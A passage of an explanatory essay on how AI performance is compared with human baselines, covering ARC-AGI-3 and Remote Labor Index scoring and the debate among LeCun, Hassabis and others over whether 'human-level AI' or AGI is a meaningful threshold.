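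Some of the answer keys were also wrong. For a question about which factors change the motion of a moving object, the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader would lose a point here, while a system trained on similar questions may have learned patterns that lead to the official answer without understanding the text.

Some flaws favored the humans. Most of the SuperGLUE human baselines took a majority vote among several people, which cancels out individual slips, so a typical member of the group would probably score lower alone. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, but that nobody could claim the opposite without better experiments.

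Estimates of human performance on a single test can also differ widely. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on its successor, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 83.8%, based on 40 puzzles. The people and the puzzles were different, so both results may be right, but a machine that scored 90% would exceed the 83.8% estimate and still score lower than the two people.

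Kevin Wei and colleagues did a much broader review for a 2025 position paper on human baselines. They used a checklist drawn from the measurement literature to assess 115 baselines used in evaluating AI models. They found that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and machines.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on two tests

Newer tests have more careful baselines, but their scores still need interpretation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 79% on the standard setup of the ARC-AGI-3 test, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic announced that the model scored 41.3% on another test, the Remote Labor Index.

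*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. The games use no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game and were paid $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. When it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, even if no one solved them all.

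The score depends on efficiency. If the baseline player finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped so that one very fast solution cannot distort the total. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline player gets 25%. Later levels count more, and an unfinished level earns nothing.

A machine could score 79% by finishing every level with 12.5% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in 79% of the games and making no progress in the rest, so the score is not the share of games solved. The baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level. About half of the finishers did worse, and people who gave up are not counted, so an average person would score below 100%. Fable 5.2 may well have outscored the average participant.

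This is fast progress, since the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. But the test measures how quickly a player learns small, unfamiliar games. By design, it leaves out language and acquired knowledge, which most human work depends on.

A model's score can also depend on the software added to it. In one game an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had built to manage its moves. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation excludes such software from its official ranking because it wants to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people helping it.

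*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures a machine's ability to do skilled work for pay. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients, and include 3D animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The machine gets the same brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. It succeeds if a majority decides that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about sixteen times the earlier rate.

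The baseline is a different specialist for each project, and no single person could match all of them, so 41.3% does not mean "41.3% of the way to human level". An architect who attempted every project would probably fail most of the animation and audio ones, and might score far below 41.3%. Even a second team of equally good specialists would score below 100%, because some of their work would be worse than the original.

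The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. It excludes physical work, projects that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done as part of a team. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the excluded work. The index covers a narrower range of work than Nilsson's employment test, although its projects are real and its scoring is much more exact.

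Even together, these two results do not show that Fable 5.2 is human-level AI, because a machine could learn games quickly and complete many freelance projects but still be unable to hold down a job. There is some evidence that this is true of current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

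### What to ask about a claim

A claim of human-level performance should come with some of the information needed to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

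Suppose a company announces that its program reads chest X-rays at human level. What that means depends first on who the humans were, because beating medical students is much easier than beating radiologists. If they were radiologists, the number of them also matters, because with only three, one unusually weak reader could decide the result.

The human participants' motivation also affects the comparison. Radiologists who are paid a flat fee to get through 500 old images may be less careful than they would be with a patient waiting. Their time and tools matter too. In a hospital they can look at earlier scans and the patient's history, which they can't do in a test that shows them one image for thirty seconds. The program may also have had help, such as several attempts at each image.

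Finally, the company should say whether the program beat the average radiologist, the best one or the majority vote of the group. A hospital with one radiologist on duty at night would want to know how the program compares with the average radiologist. At a hospital where three specialists already read every difficult scan, the program has to beat their joint verdict to be an improvement.

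## Whether human level is a real milestone

A human baseline covers one test at a time. It is a separate question whether machines will also pass a point where they are human-level overall, and whether anything important would happen there.

### The case against a single threshold

AI Impacts argues that the first machine to be at least as good as a person at every mental skill will be much better than a person at many of them. The invented scores below show why. A typical person scores 100 on each skill.

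| Skill | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Recalling facts | 100 | 80 | 900 |
| Writing reports | 100 | 10 | 300 |
| Planning a project | 100 | 5 | 180 |
| Judging what a customer wants | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Average | 100 | 100 | 696 |

Machine B has only just met the "every skill" rule. It is as good as a person at judging customers, but nearly twice as good at planning and twenty times as good at arithmetic. A machine meets the rule only when its weakest skill reaches human level, and its other skills keep improving while engineers work on that one.

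Using the average score instead makes the date too early. Machine A averages 100, although it can do little more than arithmetic and recall facts. The average also depends on how the test measures and divides skills. Suppose the 400 for arithmetic measures speed. If the test instead counts correct answers, and a person gets 95% right while the machine gets 100%, the machine's arithmetic score is 105 and its average falls to 41. If the test still measures speed but counts addition and multiplication as separate skills, the average rises to 150.

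AI Impacts considered a looser standard, "competitive with a human", for a machine that is superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so in that sense even a microscope might be superhuman. A machine can be worth as much as a person without any of the traits that make people interested in human-level AI, such as agency.

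The argument depends on machines' skills being uneven, and calculators and chess programs are evidence that they are. The argument does not apply to skills where the best possible performance is easy to reach. For example, no machine can be much better at tic-tac-toe than a person who never loses.

In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that there is no "human level", because people differ so much at any kind of cognitive work. At best the phrase refers to a range, and machines may take a long time to cross it. Chess programs were better than some players and worse than others for thirty years. Mac Hack beat an amateur in a tournament in 1967, but no program beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

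Aguirre instead grades systems from "human-competitive" to "expert-competitive" to full AGI, which does roughly all intellectual work at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no human has that kind of intelligence. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a similar scale in 2023. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists that scale's levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman, with separate ratings for narrow and general systems.

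Several grades are more informative than one threshold, but each grade still needs a definition. Aguirre describes human-competitive systems as working at the level of a typical professional in one place and at the level of an average human in another. These standards are very different for a task such as preparing a company's tax return.

The range of human ability also makes some negative verdicts about AI less convincing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes researchers who conclude from a model's failures on large logic puzzles that it cannot think at all. Many people would fail the same puzzles, and nobody concludes that they cannot think.

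The threshold may also come too late to help people prepare for the effects of AI. A system could design a dangerous virus without being able to write a good symphony. Some critics therefore advise people to drop the phrase and name the ability they are worried about. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) recommends discussing different types of AI and what each could do, instead of AGI or human-level AI.

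One proposed substitute is Holden Karnofsky's PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It means AI, whether one system or many, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is closer to what matters, since faster science could transform the world even if machines remained bad at comforting patients. But the word "all" causes the same problem as before, because an AI that did everything except run laboratory experiments would not be PASTA, yet it might speed up research enormously.

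### The case for human level

Parity with people is a meaningful threshold in the labor market. A firm that pays a translator $30 a page has no reason to buy equally good work from a machine at $31, but has a reason to at $29. This small change in price reverses the decision for every firm in the same position.

A machine that can do a whole job also matters more for employment than one that can do most of it. For example, an insurance worker might spend nine tenths of the day on paperwork and the rest inspecting damaged houses. If a machine takes over the paperwork, the worker can handle ten times as many claims, but the insurer still needs someone to visit the houses. If the machine can do the visits too, the insurer no longer needs anyone for the job.

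This supports a separate threshold for each job rather than one for all work. AI may reach the thresholds for translation and insurance work decades apart. It can also start replacing people before its work is as good as theirs, if customers will accept slightly worse work for much less money.

Another argument is that people are the only known example of broad competence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to two earlier attempts to define AGI, but rejects it. The argument is appealing because we already know that one system can have the human range of abilities, since every healthy brain does.

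Goertzel nevertheless calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, because he sees no reason to think humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. The economic argument can still hold, because employers choose between machines and people even if the human level isn't special on a scale of all possible minds.

### LeCun's objection to "general"

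Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had no doubt machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he dislikes the term AGI. He said people really mean human-level AI when they use it, and that the word "general" wrongly assumes human intelligence is general. In his view, evolution specialized human intelligence for survival, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

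LeCun uses "human-level AI" for systems that have all human capabilities and perhaps exceed humans in some. He uses *advanced machine intelligence* (AMI) for the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans, which is "not necessarily human-level", so a machine as clever as a cat might qualify. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AMI systems need to learn world models from sensory input, keep a consistent memory, plan, reason, and be controllable and safe by design.

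A *world model* takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that follows. A robot with a good one could predict that pushing a cup will knock it off the table, and choose a different action. Planning then means searching for a series of actions whose predicted result is the goal.

LeCun thinks that large language models alone will not reach human-level AI. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He proposes instead that the machine learn an abstract summary of the scene, leaving out details it cannot predict, and make its predictions about that summary. He compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

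There is some evidence that the method works. Researchers trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then plan movements that let robot arms in two laboratories pick up and put down objects, even though it had no training data from those laboratories. This is a real achievement, but picking up objects is far from human-level AI.

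Goldfeder and his colleagues, who include LeCun, also repeat LeCun's argument that errors accumulate in long outputs. If each step has probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of making no errors is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects one. LeCun accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and select the best, but he considers this a primitive kind of search and says such systems are "no longer pure LLMs".

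That qualification makes his prediction hard to test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, helped formalize and verify it. This kind of checking lets a system recover from mistakes. LeCun could reply that the result came from more than a language model, but then we can't use his claim about language models alone to predict how far the leading companies' systems will get.

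*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that LeCun said in April that it was "complete BS" to count on language models reaching human-level intelligence. He thought that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he still considered the models a dead end.

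### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with part of this. Fortune (2026) reports that both men said in January that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. A month earlier, the two had argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general.

LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the brain comes close to this.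 He conceded that any finite system must specialize somewhat, but thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are general in neither sense. With limited time, memory and attention, people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. But most of those problems are not worth solving, because nearly all the possible ways of matching inputs to outputs are random, with no pattern to learn. LeCun himself told Manyika that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random.

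Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because an ordinary laptop can also run any computation, including any learning procedure, given enough time and memory. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that a universal computer generally runs another machine's program much more slowly than that machine does, and suggests that this could make the universal computer much less intelligent. Comparisons between machines and people should focus on which useful things each can learn in a reasonable time. LeCun and Hassabis do not seem to disagree much about what people can learn.

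### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new target, *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. They want to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, rather than by benchmarking it specifically against human intelligence. They also favor specialists, because a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist would.

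The target is therefore above human level, but the definition still depends on human performance. A system must be able to beat people at any human task, although it may learn a task when needed instead of knowing it in advance. The paper's abstract is less demanding, since it mentions only the important things that people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but their proposed measure, learning speed, also requires someone to choose the tasks.

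LeCun hasn't given up the phrase "human-level" either; he used it in the Brown lecture two months after the paper. He told Manyika that he preferred "artificial super intelligence" for advanced intelligence because it assumes nothing about human intelligence. The chief executive of his own company, AMI Labs, avoids "superintelligence" as well. *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026), a news summary from July, attributes this to the lack of useful definitions.

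### Claims that machines have already arrived

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", but argue that people can recognize clear cases without one. They add that a machine need not know everything or be able to do every cognitive task, since no individual person meets that standard.

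Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for their university. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary because few humans reach it.

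Daniel Story, in another comment on the Daily Nous page, objects that their definition shifts. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body by imagining an alien who communicates only by radio, whom anyone would call intelligent. Story replies that the alien could not do everything on their list of human abilities if that list includes controlling a body. He is right about the definition as stated, but they could fix it by limiting it to non-physical tasks, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition does.

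Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more substantial objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations and that good benchmark scores are weak evidence of it. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people became less confident and the models did not.

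They also discount AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some of the problems were merely obscure. That reason does not apply to Navier–Stokes, which is famous. But their point about reliability does not depend on mathematics, and a system that solves such a problem might still be overconfident about a news source.

Other critics deny that behavior can settle the matter. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that a language model's known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain its behavior without appealing to intelligence. But neuroscientists might one day explain human behavior just as completely, and people would still be intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues more convincingly that a table large enough to list a suitable reply to every possible typed message would pass any test conducted by keyboard without being intelligent.

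Maudlin's table shows that behavior cannot define intelligence. It is not an objection to human-level AI in Nilsson's sense, because a machine that did most paid jobs would pass the employment test however it worked inside.

### One person, an expert in each field, or every skill

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. For example, out of 100 mental skills, a machine could be as good as a professional at 60, as good as an ordinary adult at another 30, and worse than almost any adult at the other 10.

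People can agree about what the machine does and still judge it by different standards. Someone who compares it with any one person will say that it does well, because few people have professional ability in more than a handful of the skills. Someone who requires it to match an expert in each field will say that it fails at 40 skills. Someone who requires only ordinary ability at every skill will say that it fails at 10.

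In September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It also notes that a more capable model than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof does not show what Astra can do. Combining the achievements of several systems would repeat the problem with Nilsson's test, which many narrow machines could pass together.

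Researchers Musser interviewed also disagreed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He doesn't think generality requires high performance. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole Internet. The two could agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI, because Bach also cares how it learned.

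### Disagreements about words and facts

One way to sort these disputes is to have people restate their views without the contested term. If they still expect different things to happen, they disagree about facts.

| Disagreement | Words or facts? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is human intelligence "general"? | Mostly words | Saying whether "general" covers all possible problems or only useful ones |
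| Have machines reached human level? | Both | Choosing a standard, then testing each skill it requires |
| Are current models reliable in unfamiliar situations? | Facts | Trials on new work, including how confident the models are when wrong |
| Do machines need world models of the kind LeCun proposes? | Facts, once "language model" has a definition | Comparing systems built with and without them |
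| Will the largest effects come before machines match people at everything? | Facts | Tracking particular abilities and their effects |

Maudlin's objection is about what intelligence is, so it fits neither category. Two people could both predict every answer a machine will give and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one judges intelligence by behavior and the other by how the behavior is produced.
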